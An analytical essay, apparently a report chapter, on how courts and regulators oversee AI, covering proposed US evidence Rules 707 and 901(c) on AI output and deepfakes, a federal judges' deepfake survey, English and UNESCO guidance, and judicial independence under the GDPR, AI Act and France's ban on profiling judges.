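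Some federal courts already use AI tools that need monitoring. In the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, people without lawyers brought 49% of appeals last year. Their papers are often handwritten, and the court uses AI to turn them into readable text. The Fifth, Sixth and Ninth Circuits also use AI to check tens of thousands of filings against their formal requirements. Jeffrey Sutton, chief judge of the Sixth Circuit, said the software flags what the person needs to correct but doesn't reject the appeal.

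That is a sensible limit, but a wrong alert could still do harm. A prisoner who is asked to file again may give up, and the court would see an abandoned appeal rather than an AI error. The courts could check for this by counting how many flagged filings were correct and how many people never filed again. For handwriting, a clerk could quickly compare a random sample of the typed versions with the originals.

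Judges have adopted AI faster than the judiciary has made official decisions about it. In March 2026, one Judicial Conference committee was consulting five others on whether to enable generative AI in the legal research products that the judiciary buys (Judicial Conference of the United States, 2026). Three months earlier, the federal judges whom Jaitley and colleagues surveyed were already using AI features in legal databases more than general chatbots. Some of these features may not be generative, and some chambers may have had access by another route. The committee could check both possibilities in usage logs, which would also show which features judges had found useful.

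No published result shows that the task force changed a rule or a tool because of a report from a judge, clerk or lawyer. Its unpublished recommendations may include such cases, but outsiders can't check. New York's state courts have been more open. Their advisory committee on AI published its policies and recommendations in January 2026, according to the New York State Unified Court System's *Advisory Committee on AI and the Courts Issues Inaugural Annual Report* (2026). Lawyers can compare successive annual reports to see which recommendations the courts have acted on.

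### England's pilots and steering group

In England and Wales, the judiciary first advised individual judges and later added a supervising body. Under the October 2025 guidance, judges are personally responsible for whatever appears in their name. The guidance has a procedure for reporting accidental disclosures, but none for a judge who discovers that an AI summary was wrong.

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's position statement of 9 October 2026 may fill this gap. A steering group chaired by the lead judge for AI will assess each new tool or use before it goes ahead and give people a route to raise concerns, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*. The judiciary also promises to keep its approach under review as pilots and everyday use reveal new risks. How well the route works will depend on details such as whether court clerks can use it directly and whether anyone has to reply.

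The pilots covered transcription, summaries, redaction, chronologies and several other tasks. *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026) reports that they also tested how reliable the tools were and how much human checking the output needed. Green wanted agencies to produce similar evidence before adopting an algorithm, but few courts seem to have collected it.

The results would be especially useful for summaries. Under the 2025 guidance, judges in England and Wales "must always read the underlying documents". A summary may help a judge who does so navigate a large file, but it saves little reading time, so a judge who saves a lot of time has probably skipped some of the reading. If the pilots recorded how long judges spent on the documents with and without a summary, the steering group could find out whether this is happening.

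In its 2026 position statement, the judiciary writes that "lessons learnt from these pilots have shaped this statement". One change since 2025 could be an example. Much of the 2025 advice concerned how to use public chatbots safely, while the 2026 statement permits only approved tools, which must keep their data in the United Kingdom and have no access to the web. But the judiciary may have adopted these limits for general security reasons. No published pilot report links a particular lesson to a particular rule, so outsiders cannot verify the claim. The steering group is also too new to have published any results.

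### UNESCO's guidelines and Paraguay

Many judiciaries have no such body. They can adapt UNESCO's *Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals* as a model. UNESCO completed the guidelines in 2025 after a public consultation on a draft. Judges, legal scholars, training institutions and technology experts contributed to them, according to CADE's *UNESCO issues global guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence in courts*. The guidelines cover an AI system's whole life, from procurement to evaluation in use. UNESCO can't enforce them, and presents them as a reference for national and local rules.

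The law firm Marval's *UNESCO Sets Guidelines for AI Use in Courts* describes a recommendation that judicial authorities periodically assess how their members use AI, to identify good practice, prevent misuse and detect harm. This can reveal uses that a register of systems would miss, such as a judge's private chatbot account. The survey of American federal judges was similar, but outside researchers ran it, and only once so far. A judicial council could ask the same questions every year and compare the answers with its logs. If 10% of judges said they used AI to draft and the logs showed 30%, the council would learn that some judges were reluctant to admit it or didn't realise that their ordinary software contained AI.

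Paraguay's Supreme Court has adopted AI rules with support from UNESCO, which included training for the courts. AI may assist judges but not replace their decisions, and courts must disclose when an AI tool influences a case, according to Digital Watch's *Paraguay introduces AI rules for courts with UNESCO support and human oversight*. Colombia's judicial council also worked with UNESCO and based its guidelines on the earlier draft. Judges and staff there must disclose whether they used AI in a decision, which tool they used, and how, the Victorian Law Reform Commission notes.

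If judges disclosed their use of AI, an assessor would have a list of cases to examine. A duty to disclose should produce more disclosures than Brazil's voluntary system does, but a judge who doesn't disclose using AI runs little risk unless somebody checks.

Neither UNESCO nor Paraguay's Supreme Court has published an assessment showing how Paraguayan judges use AI, or a rule changed in response to one. For a small first assessment, an auditor could pick 100 recent rulings at random, ask each judge's office in confidence which AI tools it had used, and count how many of those uses appear in the rulings.

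## How judges' and lawyers' comments change the rules on AI

A court can use an audit like that to learn how its own judges use AI. A committee writing a rule for every court also needs to know how the rule would work in future cases, so it usually publishes a draft and asks judges, lawyers and the public to identify problems. From 2024 to 2026, the American judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules followed this process for proposed Rule 707, which would require a party to show that an AI system's output is reliable before a jury sees it.

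The committee has nine members: five judges, two lawyers in private practice, a federal public defender and a Justice Department lawyer. These judges and lawyers make policy on AI, but they disagreed about what was happening in courtrooms. The committee's reporter, the law professor Daniel Capra, prepares the drafts and responds to the comments.

### The gap in the rules

When a party calls an expert in an American federal court, Rule 702 requires the party to show the judge that the expert's opinion is reliable. If a machine produces the same conclusion and no expert testifies, the party may not have to show this. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026), the committee's chair, Judge Jesse Furman, gives the example of a facial recognition match presented by a witness who merely "pressed the button" and does not know how the system works. An expert who relied on the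 same match would have to defend it under Rule 702, so a party could face an easier test by not calling an expert.

Other evidence rules don't hold software output to the standard that Rule 702 sets for expert opinion, under which the judge must be persuaded that the opinion is more likely than not reliable. The hearsay rule keeps out many statements made outside court because nobody can cross-examine the speaker, but it probably doesn't apply to software. Rule 902(13) lets a party authenticate computer output with a written certificate, which shows where the output came from but not that it is right. Under Rule 901(b)(9), a party can authenticate output by showing that the process "produces an accurate result", but needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to think so.

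The committee drafted a separate rule because it didn't want to amend Rule 702, which had last changed in 2023 and covers every kind of expert. The version published in August 2025 covered "machine-generated" evidence that a party offers without an expert and that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. The evidence would have to pass the four tests in Rule 702. The draft exempted "simple scientific instruments".

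The Federal Rules of Evidence mostly don't apply when a judge decides on bail or a sentence, so Rule 707 would not have helped a federal defendant challenge a risk score in those decisions.

### Applying the four tests to a facial recognition match

Suppose that a man is on trial for robbing a shop at night. A detective ran a frame from the security camera through a facial recognition program, which searched 500,000 police photographs and picked out the defendant's. The detective knows how to upload a picture but not how the program compares faces. Under Rule 707, the prosecution would have to satisfy the judge on four points:

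1. **The match will help the jury.** It probably will if the defendant denies being the robber and the frame is too poor for jurors to compare the faces themselves.
2. **It rests on sufficient facts or data.** The judge would ask how much of the robber's face the frame shows, and whether the photographs used to train the program included enough people like the defendant.
3. **It comes from reliable principles and methods.** Suppose that in independent tests, the program wrongly matched two different people once in every 100,000 comparisons. That sounds impressive, but a search of 500,000 photographs would produce about five wrong matches, so the judge would want to know how the police ruled out other candidates.
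4. **The program applied those methods reliably in this case.** If the tests used clear photographs taken from the front, they say little about a dark frame filmed from above.

The detective couldn't answer the last three points, so the judge would probably exclude the match. The prosecution might succeed if it brought an expert with test results from similar night-time footage. The police could still use the match as a lead and look for other evidence.

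Some AI systems are so complex that nobody can explain how they reached a result. The committee's explanatory note on its revised draft says judges should usually exclude such output. A party could still get it admitted by having an expert describe how the system was trained and by producing studies showing that it rarely makes mistakes. Under the note, judges should also consider whether the system keeps records that let someone reproduce the result, and whether the other side and independent researchers have had access to the system. Loomis, the Wisconsin defendant whose COMPAS score was calculated by a secret method, had no such access.

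### From the first draft to the October symposium

The committee began studying AI in 2023 and agreed in November 2024 to develop rules. Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules* quotes one member, Judge Richard Sullivan, who was persuaded that a rule was needed because there might be no witness who could explain how a machine learns. In May 2025 the committee voted to seek public comment, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary Panel Tees Up AI Evidence Rule for Public Comment* (2025). In June the Standing Committee, which supervises the judiciary's rules committees, approved publication of the proposed rule.

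Minutes in the May 2026 agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) record that nobody had commented on the draft rule on AI-created evidence by 5 November 2025, almost halfway through the comment period. The committee held two hearings the following January. Five witnesses spoke at the first, and several had concerns, according to Bloomberg Law's *Draft Courts Rule on AI-Created Evidence Draws Lawyers’ Scrutiny* (2026). The second drew the most extensive opposition so far, but Overley (2026), in *Attacks Haven't Killed Judiciary's AI Rule, May Strengthen It*, thought the criticism was constructive enough to improve the rule's chances.

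By the deadline of 16 February 2026, the committee had received 59 written comments on Rule 707. Three supported it without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The agenda book gives a total of more than 70 comments, which may include late comments or the 15 on another rule published at the same time.

That other rule, which would make it harder for prosecutors to use past convictions to discredit defendants who testify, advanced much more easily. All but one of the 15 comments strongly supported it, including one from the Federal Magistrate Judges Association, and on 7 May the committee voted seven to two to recommend final approval. At the same meeting, it decided not to proceed with Rule 707 for the time being. Members preferred a revised draft, but the changes were large enough to require a second round of public comment, and they wanted to hear from AI specialists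 and trial lawyers first.

The advisory committee planned a symposium for October 2026 with separate panels. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from the business-backed group Lawyers for Civil Justice, describes the symposium's purpose as deciding whether Rule 707 and a companion rule on deepfakes are necessary and, if so, how to make them workable as technology changes. By early November, Law360 reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project. That isn't a final vote, but no rule is in place two years after the committee agreed to draft one.

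### What the comments changed

The comments changed the text a good deal:

| Objection or request | Revised draft |
|---|---|
| "Machine-generated" was too broad, and might cover emails, faxes or a plain copy of a phone's contents | Covers only "artificial intelligence", with a definition from a 2020 law |
| "Simple scientific instruments" was too vague | Drops this exemption, but exempts facts that a judge can accept without proof |
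| The other side needs warning | Requires reasonable notice |
| An expert should always have to vouch for the system | Ordinarily requires an expert, but allows other proof in exceptional circumstances |
| Machines need tests of their own | Keeps the four tests, but writes them out instead of referring to Rule 702 |

The new definition may bring back some of the old problem. It covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. A spreadsheet that forecasts a company's lost profits arguably fits, though few people would call it AI. The Justice Department's representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, noted that her department uses a different definition. She also doubted that the exemption for accepted facts would reliably protect established technologies, because judges differ in what they accept without proof. Capra gave a distance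 taken from Google Maps as an example of what the exemption would cover.

Commenters disagreed most about whether to require experts. Some wanted one in every case. Others thought unbiased tests could show that a system was reliable, and that a strict requirement would become outdated as systems improved. Capra gave the committee three versions. One required an expert to establish reliability, and another also required the expert to testify at trial. Members preferred the third, which normally requires an expert but lets a judge rely on something else, such as convincing validation studies. In its note, the committee acknowledges that once the judge has admitted the evidence, the party could show it to the jury without the expert, leaving the other side nobody to cross-examine. The committee suggests that the judge warn jurors not to assume a machine is right.

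Parties can already offer AI output without an expert, and Rule 707 would add a test that they may now avoid. Several critics nevertheless feared that the rule would encourage parties to replace experts with software. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) supported the rule's aims but argued that its text would probably encourage unreliable evidence. These critics misread what the rule would do, but their concern about how lawyers might react was reasonable, because a lawyer who had never considered offering AI output without an expert could take a rule on the subject as permission. The revised note addresses this concern by stating that the rule isn't meant to encourage the practice and that parties will ordinarily find the tests impossible to meet without an expert.

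The request for separate tests was harder to satisfy. Testimony submitted for the first hearing of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) objected that judges would have to translate the vocabulary of human experts "into the world of machines, models and algorithms". Capra replied that experts often use AI themselves, so with separate tests a judge might have to assess the same program by one standard when an expert relied on it and by another when no expert did. His argument about consistency is convincing, but it is less useful to a judge who has to decide what "reliable application" means for a neural network. The note's list of questions helps with that decision.

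### Whether the problem exists yet

The most basic disagreement was about whether AI evidence was already causing problems. In a letter quoted by Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, the Justice Department wrote that Rule 707 was "likely to create problems where few problems currently exist". The letter included a full-page diagram to show that existing rules already cover AI evidence. In May, Shapiro told the committee that her department would prefer no rule at all. She argued that parties weren't yet offering AI evidence without an expert, and that judges can already ask for one under Rule 611, which gives them control over how parties present evidence.

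Nicole Owens, the federal public defender in Idaho, told the same meeting that defenders were already seeing such evidence. She said that a straight copy of a phone made with Cellebrite, a data extraction tool, may not need an expert, but if someone feeds the copy into an AI tool to find patterns or infer relationships, the tool is doing an expert's work. Furman reports that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the New York City Bar Association also thought the problem had already arisen, especially in criminal cases. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule, arguing that AI output often works like expert testimony and should meet the same standard.

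Each side's position fits its interests. Prosecutors offer much of the evidence that the rule would restrict, and defenders have to answer it. Either side may still be right, but their interests are a reason to look for evidence from someone else. Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor who helped develop the rule, pointed out that under the present rules a judge could admit a phone tool's conclusion about who a suspect's key contacts are through an ordinary witness, with no test of reliability. Her point holds however common the problem is. Shapiro is right that a judge could also demand an expert. The rule would make this a requirement, which matters most to a defendant whose lawyer doesn't know what to ask for.

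If Shapiro is right that the evidence is rare, Rule 707 would impose little burden, because judges would seldom have to apply it. Her better objection is that the rule could cover familiar technology that contains some AI, forcing prosecutors to find experts for evidence that courts now accept routinely. That burden would depend on how the rule defines the technology it covers, which is why the committee wanted advice from technologists.

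### Deepfakes and draft Rule 901(c)

Rule 707 deals with evidence that everyone agrees came from AI. With a deepfake, by contrast, the party offering the recording presents it as genuine. Maura Grossman, a lawyer and researcher, and Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, write in *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI-Generated Evidence* (2025) that generated images and sound have become so realistic that even computer scientists find it nearly impossible to tell them from real ones.

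The usual test of authenticity is easy to pass. Under Rule 901(a), a party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is what the party says it is. A witness recognising the voice may be enough to authenticate a recording, though a good fake would sound like the right person too.

Under the committee's working draft of Rule 901(c), the party challenging an item must first produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI fabricated some or all of it. If the challenger does so, the party offering the item must persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. For example, an employer might offer a recording of an employee admitting theft, and the employee might show that the phone that supposedly made it was switched off that day. If the judge puts the chance that the recording is genuine at 40%, the judge would exclude it under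 the draft. Under the present rule, the jury could still hear it if a colleague recognised the voice.

Grimm and Grossman proposed a rule with a similar first step but a different second one, according to NAPCO's *The End of Reality* (2025). The party offering the item would have to show that its value as evidence outweighs its prejudicial effect on the challenger. A judge could then consider how much damage a fake would do, as well as how likely the item is to be fake. But the employee's recording would be very valuable if genuine and very damaging if fake, so two judges with the same doubts might easily disagree under this rule, whereas the committee's version gives them only one question to answer.

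Members of the committee found weaknesses in their own draft. Shapiro asked how anyone could produce evidence of fabrication if the fakes are undetectable. Capra replied that circumstances such as the device a file came from or the files stored beside it can reveal a fake. Furman worried instead that the first step might be too easy, because a defendant could simply swear that he wasn't the person in the video. Shapiro expected last-minute claims that would force prosecutors to stop a trial and find an expert.

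She also suggested that defendants in child exploitation cases might use the rule to exclude the AI-generated images they were charged over. Capra explained that this misread the draft, since the prosecution would acknowledge that AI had made the images.

The draft had already changed in response to comments on Rule 707. It gained a definition of generative AI and a duty to give notice, which Capra added at the Justice Department's suggestion. In May, Shapiro predicted that judges would rarely enforce that duty against criminal defendants, who don't like to reveal their trial strategy. After discussion, members simplified the duty so that an oral warning at a pretrial conference could be enough.

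Some members doubted that deepfakes needed their own rule. One argued that courts have long dealt with forgeries that are hard to detect, and that offering a fake is a crime. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, argued in 2020 that courts already had the tools they needed and still thinks so, according to Starling Lab (2026). Furman thought deepfakes differed from older forgeries because they are so easy to make, hard to detect and powerful when jurors see or hear them.

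Courts have reached different results in the few cases decided so far. A New York appeals court excluded a video as a possible deepfake that had not been sufficiently authenticated. A dissent objected that the majority was making parties prove in every case that their evidence wasn't fake. A federal court in Virginia accepted a witness's testimony that a video was authentic, despite a credible challenge. Capra said his draft would change both results.

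### Asking every trial judge

In November 2025, several judges did not want to propose anything until they knew how often deepfakes came up, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary Panel Debates AI, Deepfakes as Shutdown Continues*. Furman suggested that the Federal Judicial Center, the judiciary's research arm, could ask. By mid-January the center was preparing a questionnaire for every federal trial judge, Overley (2026) reported in *Judiciary AI Rule Draws Fire As Judges Get Deepfakes Survey*. It released the results on 25 March, in time for the committee's May meeting, according to Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges*.

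Of the judges surveyed, 45% replied, about twice the response rate in the random-sample survey of federal judges' own AI use. Of the 931 who replied, 15 (1.6%) had encountered a deepfake challenge. Among the other judges, 82% said they would require some initial showing before looking into a claim of fabrication, as the draft would. A narrow majority of this group also thought the rules should change to deal with deepfakes.

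The missing replies from about 1,140 judges are unlikely to change the main finding. If these judges had encountered challenges at the same rate as those who replied, the total would be about 33 judges. Even if they were five times as likely to have encountered one, the overall share would be only about 5%.

A bigger limitation is that the survey asked about challenges, and a fake that fools everybody is never challenged. One judge described a case in which a defendant pleaded guilty to obstructing justice after fabricating audiovisual evidence that got another person indicted. The fabrication came up only at sentencing, and no judge ruled on whether the evidence was authentic. The survey therefore shows how often judges would have needed the procedure in Rule 901(c), which was the committee's immediate question, but not how many fakes reach court. It also left out state courts, where Furman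 thought the problem might appear first, for example in family cases.

IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Meta warned in October 2026 that deepfakes could make evidence harder to trust in American courts. Capra had told the committee in May that even the companies developing AI tools couldn't reliably detect deepfakes. If so, a low number of challenges is less reassuring than it looks, because lawyers may not know which recordings to challenge.

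### What comments and surveys each miss

Unlike a survey of every judge, a collection of comments can't be used to estimate how common a problem is. People write to a committee when they know about a rule, care about it and have time. Suppose that 2,000 lawyers mildly favour a proposal and 50 strongly oppose it. If 25 from each side write in, the committee sees an even split. So the 27 comments supporting Rule 707 with changes and the 27 opposing it don't show what most lawyers think. One letter may also represent thousands of members, or a single person.

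Comments are much better than questionnaires at finding faults in a text. The committee would not have used a questionnaire to ask judges whether "machine-generated" covers a fax, because it hadn't thought of that as a problem. One letter that describes a fault can be more useful than 50 that give only an opinion, so the committee was right not to treat the comments as votes.

The committee used its survey to ask about deepfakes, but it needed a survey just as much for the factual dispute over Rule 707. Defenders said parties were already offering AI output without experts, and the Justice Department said they weren't. The Federal Judicial Center could ask judges how often this had happened in the past year, what kind of system was involved and whether anyone objected. Judges might not recognise all AI output, so the center could also ask prosecutors and defenders about a random sample of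 their closed cases.

The Justice Department has been working on its own survey of fabricated evidence, but it covers administrative law judges, who decide matters such as disability benefits within government agencies. The department wants to learn what these judges need and whether it matters to them if a fake was made with AI or ordinary software. When a committee member asked why the survey didn't cover the lawyers who present evidence in federal court, the department's Kira Antell agreed that surveying them would be a useful next step. The department hoped to have results in September 2026.

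### A narrower question in England and Wales

The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, consulted in 2026 on the use of AI to prepare court documents. It recommended that witnesses declare that AI didn't shape their evidence, which is simpler than Rule 707's approach. A judge wouldn't have to decide whether a program is reliable, because the declaration is meant to keep AI out of the witness's account altogether. The witness also knows better than anyone whose words are in the statement.

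A declaration has limits too. A witness may not know that a solicitor used software to tidy up the statement, so the solicitor would have to tell them. Spelling checkers and transcription programs now use AI, and the witness needs to know whether those count. English drafters can't entirely avoid having to define AI, but a mistake would do less damage because it would affect only one kind of document, rather than every machine whose output might reach a jury. The recommendation also covers only civil cases, so it wouldn't have stopped the police officer who asked Copilot for a statement that would make a judge weep.

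The council only advises, so a separate committee would have to write any new rule. Both consultations could therefore produce a carefully argued proposal without changing what happens in court.

### The cost of waiting

American evidence rules are slow to change even when everyone agrees. After public comment, a draft needs approval from the advisory committee, the Standing Committee, the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court, and then Congress has several months to block it. Furman told members in May 2026 that Rule 901(c) couldn't take effect before December 2028 even if they published it that summer. On the same timetable, a draft published in summer 2027 would take effect in December 2029 at the earliest, five years after the committee agreed to start drafting.

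The committee plans to perfect the text of Rule 901(c), its rule for deepfakes, and hold it until courts need it. But the finished draft would still have to go through public comment and the approvals. If deepfake challenges became common in early 2027, judges would be without the rule for more than two years. The committee can't act quickly once a problem is clear, which weakens the case for waiting for one.

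Acting too quickly is also risky, because many states model their rules on the federal ones. A bad definition would spread and take years to correct. James Dever, the judge who chairs the Standing Committee, called deliberation "a feature and not a bug". The history of Rule 707 partly supports him. The text published in August 2025 had an undefined exemption and no duty to give notice, and commenters pointed out both faults before they could affect a trial.

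The case for moving ahead seems stronger for Rule 707 than for Rule 901(c). Defenders report that the evidence is already in their cases, and judges routinely apply the four tests to experts. The survey found few deepfake challenges, and members still disagree about whether the first step of Rule 901(c) would be too hard or too easy. The committee could have sent the revised Rule 707 out for comment in 2026 while it continued to study deepfakes. Instead, it chose to consider the two proposals together, partly so that it could publish both at once, and the less developed one delayed the other.

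Judges could have some of the benefit much sooner. A few years ago the committee drafted safeguards for trials in which jurors may question witnesses, but never adopted them as a rule. It sent the draft to the Federal Judicial Center, which included the guidance in its handbook for trial judges. The center could also add the questions about training data, independent testing and records from the note to Rule 707. A judge could then use them at the next trial, although a defendant couldn't insist on it.

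## Judicial independence and the limits of shared oversight

Feedback requires judges to work with the people who write rules and inspect software, but judicial independence limits how closely they can do so. Five of the nine members of the committee that drafted Rule 707 are judges. If the rule takes effect, one of those judges may have to interpret it in a trial where the interpretation could send the defendant to prison. Judges' experience helped improve the draft, but the defendant might still prefer a judge who had no part in writing it.

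### The judge and the institution

Judicial independence protects both individual judges and the courts as an institution. An independent judge decides each case on the facts and the law, without pressure from a government, a litigant or a more senior judge. Independent courts run their own work, such as assigning cases, without orders from the government or parliament. The UN's basic principles on judicial independence rule out interference "direct or indirect, from any quarter or for any reason", as Satterthwaite (2025) notes in *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems*. Margaret Satterthwaite, an independent expert, wrote the report for the UN General Assembly as Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers.

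The independence of individual judges and the independence of the court as an institution can each fail without the other. A court president who denied judges promotion for overriding a drafting program would put pressure on individual judges, even if no outsider had interfered with the court. A justice ministry that chose the program for every court could weaken the institution even if each judge remained free to reject the program's drafts, because the ministry's choice would affect which arguments judges saw first.

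Whoever controls the assignment of cases can influence outcomes by choosing the judge, even without telling a judge how to decide. In Poland, software assigns cases to judges at random. In a single draw it gave one judge 56 cases and others few or none, according to Satterthwaite. A lottery with equal odds would almost never produce that result, but the program might have been evening out earlier workloads. Because nobody had published the source code, it was hard to tell a sensible correction from an error or manipulation. In February 2025 a Warsaw court referred questions about the system to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

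### What courts and regulators could learn from each other

Supporters of shared oversight can argue that courts see how AI tools behave in real cases, while regulators can examine how the tools work. If the two share what they know, courts will choose better tools and regulators will write better rules. They can share this knowledge without discussing anyone's case, so judges stay independent.

Courts know things that regulators don't. In the hypothetical employment court, only someone with the case file could see that the program had counted the time limit from the wrong date. But judges' knowledge has gaps too. Satterthwaite points out that the people who work in the justice system are often not the people who have legal problems. A judge sees tenants who file bad claims written by a chatbot, but not those who never file because they believed its wrong advice.

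Regulators' technical advantage comes partly from their legal powers. Under *Article 74* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, they can demand a provider's documentation and the data it used to train and test a high-risk system. They can also get the source code if they need it to judge whether the system complies and other tests have proved insufficient. A court that buys software has no such rights unless it writes them into the contract. But regulators also need staff who can understand the documents. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou (2025), in *Market surveillance and control of AI systems in the Union market*, doubt that data protection authorities have the resources for their new role, since they already struggle to enforce data protection law.

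The value of an exchange depends on who takes part. The comments on Rule 707 exposed faults in the draft, but vendors and large law firms can afford to attend every meeting, while most defendants don't know the meetings exist. Satterthwaite warns that so few companies sell this technology that a court may be unable to switch suppliers, and that trade secrets can keep the court from assessing errors and bias. The court then has to rely on the vendor's account of how well the product works.

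Large companies that are often in court have another advantage, because they hold records of many private settlements and can use them to train their own AI. The Paris Bar offers free or subsidised legal AI tools to lawyers who work alone or in pairs. This narrows the gap in tools, but these lawyers still have no comparable settlement records.

### Why leaving out case details may not be enough

Courts and regulators can discuss a great deal without mentioning a case. For example, a court can report that version 4.2 of a transcription program drops the word "not" without affecting any judge's independence. Protecting that independence is harder when the fault lies in how a tool drafts or recommends decisions, because a regulator then has to compare the tool's output with what judges did.

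A court's monthly totals can reveal how often an individual judge overrides an AI tool. Suppose a court with four judges publishes a total of 48 overrides of a drafting tool in March and 20 in April, when one judge was on leave. If the other three worked as usual, anyone who knows the court can work out that the absent judge made about 28 of the March overrides. A government that loses many cases before that judge could use the figure to call the judge erratic. According to Satterthwaite, the UN Secretary-General has warned that judges may face reprisals for departing from AI recommendations.

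A regulator can also influence judges without learning anything about them. For example, it might find that a drafting tool's drafts favour tenants in 60% of disputes, whereas judges used to favour them in 50%, and tell the provider to reduce the figure. The tool may have been biased, or it may have applied a tenant protection law that judges had overlooked. If the regulator is wrong, thousands of later drafts will be based on its mistaken view of the law, even though it never intervened in an individual case. Correcting the date from which a program counts a time limit is much safer, provided that the law on the date is clear.

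Feedback between judges, lawyers and policymakers can threaten judicial independence even when it avoids individual cases, because it can put pressure on an identifiable judge or push a whole court in one direction.

### Where European law draws the line

Under Article 55(3) of the GDPR, data protection authorities cannot supervise "processing operations of courts acting in their judicial capacity". A recital, which explains the law's purpose, adds that countries should be able to give this supervision to bodies within the judicial system.

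The CJEU interpreted Article 55(3) in *X, Z v Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* (2022), case C-245/20. After a hearing at the Dutch Council of State in 2018, a journalist approached Z, a litigant, and X, Z's representative. The journalist had court documents showing X's name and address and Z's national identification number. The court's press office had lent reporters copies for the day to help them follow the hearing. X and Z complained to the data protection authority, which replied that it had no power over the matter.

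The EU judges agreed with the authority. They held that a court can act in its "judicial capacity" even when it isn't using data to decide a particular case. The term covers everything a court does with data in the course of its judicial activity, if outside supervision would be likely to influence its judges' independence or weigh on their decisions, "directly or indirectly". That includes choosing what to give journalists about a pending case. By the same reasoning, it almost certainly includes using AI to summarise evidence, but probably not using payroll software.

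Z argued that this left people without a remedy. The CJEU replied that lawmakers had excluded only supervision by an external authority, not all supervision. That is less reassuring given how the complaint was handled in the Netherlands, where the person who decided how to respond was the one whose position it challenged. The authority forwarded the complaint to a data protection commission that the administrative courts had set up, which passed it to the president of the court's judicial division. He had already written to X confirming the practice. In response to the complaint, he consulted the commission and then published a new policy on access to court files.

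Courts must obey the GDPR in their judicial work, even though the data protection authority can't enforce it against them there. In June 2026 the EU judges ruled in *NTH Haustechnik*, a German company's dispute with an employee, that a court acting in its judicial capacity must ensure compliance when it handles data about people outside the case (reported in Lexxion's *Data Protection Insider, Issue 156*). A judge who pastes a witness's medical history into a chatbot can therefore break the law, and the authority can't intervene.

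Article 74(8) of the AI Act instead requires each country to give the supervision of high-risk AI systems for justice to its data protection authority, or to another authority that meets the same conditions. The authority's work must "in no way affect the independence of judicial authorities" or otherwise interfere with their judicial work. The same authority may therefore supervise an AI system that handles data in a court case while having no power over how the court handles that data. Article 74(9) is stricter for the EU's own court, giving the European Data Protection Supervisor no authority over the CJEU when the court acts judicially.

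A regulator can avoid most of the difficulty by dealing with the provider. To investigate the employment court's program, it could read the provider's documents, run the program on invented case files and demand a correction. It clearly couldn't order a judge to change a ruling. Asking the court for all 140 drafts, together with the judges' changes, is a less clear case, because the drafts would show how widespread the fault was but also which arguments each judge had rejected. If judges read the AI Act's clause as broadly as the CJEU read the GDPR's, the court could probably refuse. It could instead offer the faulty passages without the judges' names. If the court had built the program itself, the regulator would have no separate provider to approach, and almost every request would go to the court, whose independence the clause protects.

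### France's ban on profiling judges

France has gone furthest to stop people from using data to rank judges. A 2016 law opened court decisions to the public in bulk, and a 2019 law left judges' names in them by default but made it a crime to use the names for certain purposes. *Amendement No 1425* (Terlier, Forteza and colleagues, 2018), the governing party's amendment that began the ban, proposed banning the reuse of judges' and court clerks' identity data with the purpose or effect of evaluating, analysing, comparing or predicting their real or supposed professional practices. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of €300,000.

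The amendment's sponsors wanted to prevent rankings that call one judge harsher than another, or more favourable to women than to men. A government inquiry had earlier warned of personal campaigns against judges and of forum shopping (choosing a court in the hope of getting a favourable judge). It also warned that people would come to think that results depend on the judge and not on the law. *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33*, by the developer of the analytics project SupraLegem, who writes as pommedeterresautee, recounts the sponsors' aim and the inquiry's warnings.

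Rankings can also mislead. Suppose 100 judges each decide 40 similar disputes, and each judge is equally likely to rule for either side. By chance alone, the top-ranked judge would typically have sided with claimants about 70% of the time and the bottom-ranked judge about 30%. A newspaper could call the first a friend of claimants and the second an enemy, although both have the same tendency to rule for claimants.

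But some differences between judges are real, and the public has good reason to know about them. Shefet writes in *Profiling of judges* (2020) that profiles are meant to identify judges' personal preferences and perhaps their bias. Angelova and colleagues had to compare judges to find out whose overrides helped. A researcher who did the same with the names in French court decisions would risk prosecution even without publishing any names, because the ban covers analysis as well as publication.

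The ban is also easier to enforce against people who publish their results than against those who don't. A large law firm can keep a private file on the judges it meets every month without anyone outside the firm knowing, while a small firm or a journalist would have to rely on public data. The ban therefore protects judges from public rankings but may do little about the private advantage that worries Satterthwaite.

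The ban wouldn't necessarily stop a court from ranking its own judges, because it is part of the law on published decisions and an internal log of overrides isn't a published decision. Judges may face more danger from inside the court than from newspapers, since a court president controls assignments and can influence careers. Satterthwaite describes AI tools in Chinese courts that monitor and evaluate judges' decisions and so reward judges who conform to the model's output. A rule on override logs should therefore forbid their use in promotion and discipline. It could let judges see their own figures, as in the feedback planned for Texas, and give researchers records that identify judges only by code.

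France may now go further and hide the names of all judges, clerks and lawyers in its open database of court decisions. A working group proposed this almost unanimously, citing threats and insults on social media that target judges by name, according to the Ministère de la Justice's *Rapport sur l’évolution de l’open data des décisions de justice* (2025). At present, judges can have their names removed only by showing a particular risk to their safety or privacy. The national bar council opposed hiding judges' names but said that if they were hidden, lawyers' names should be too.

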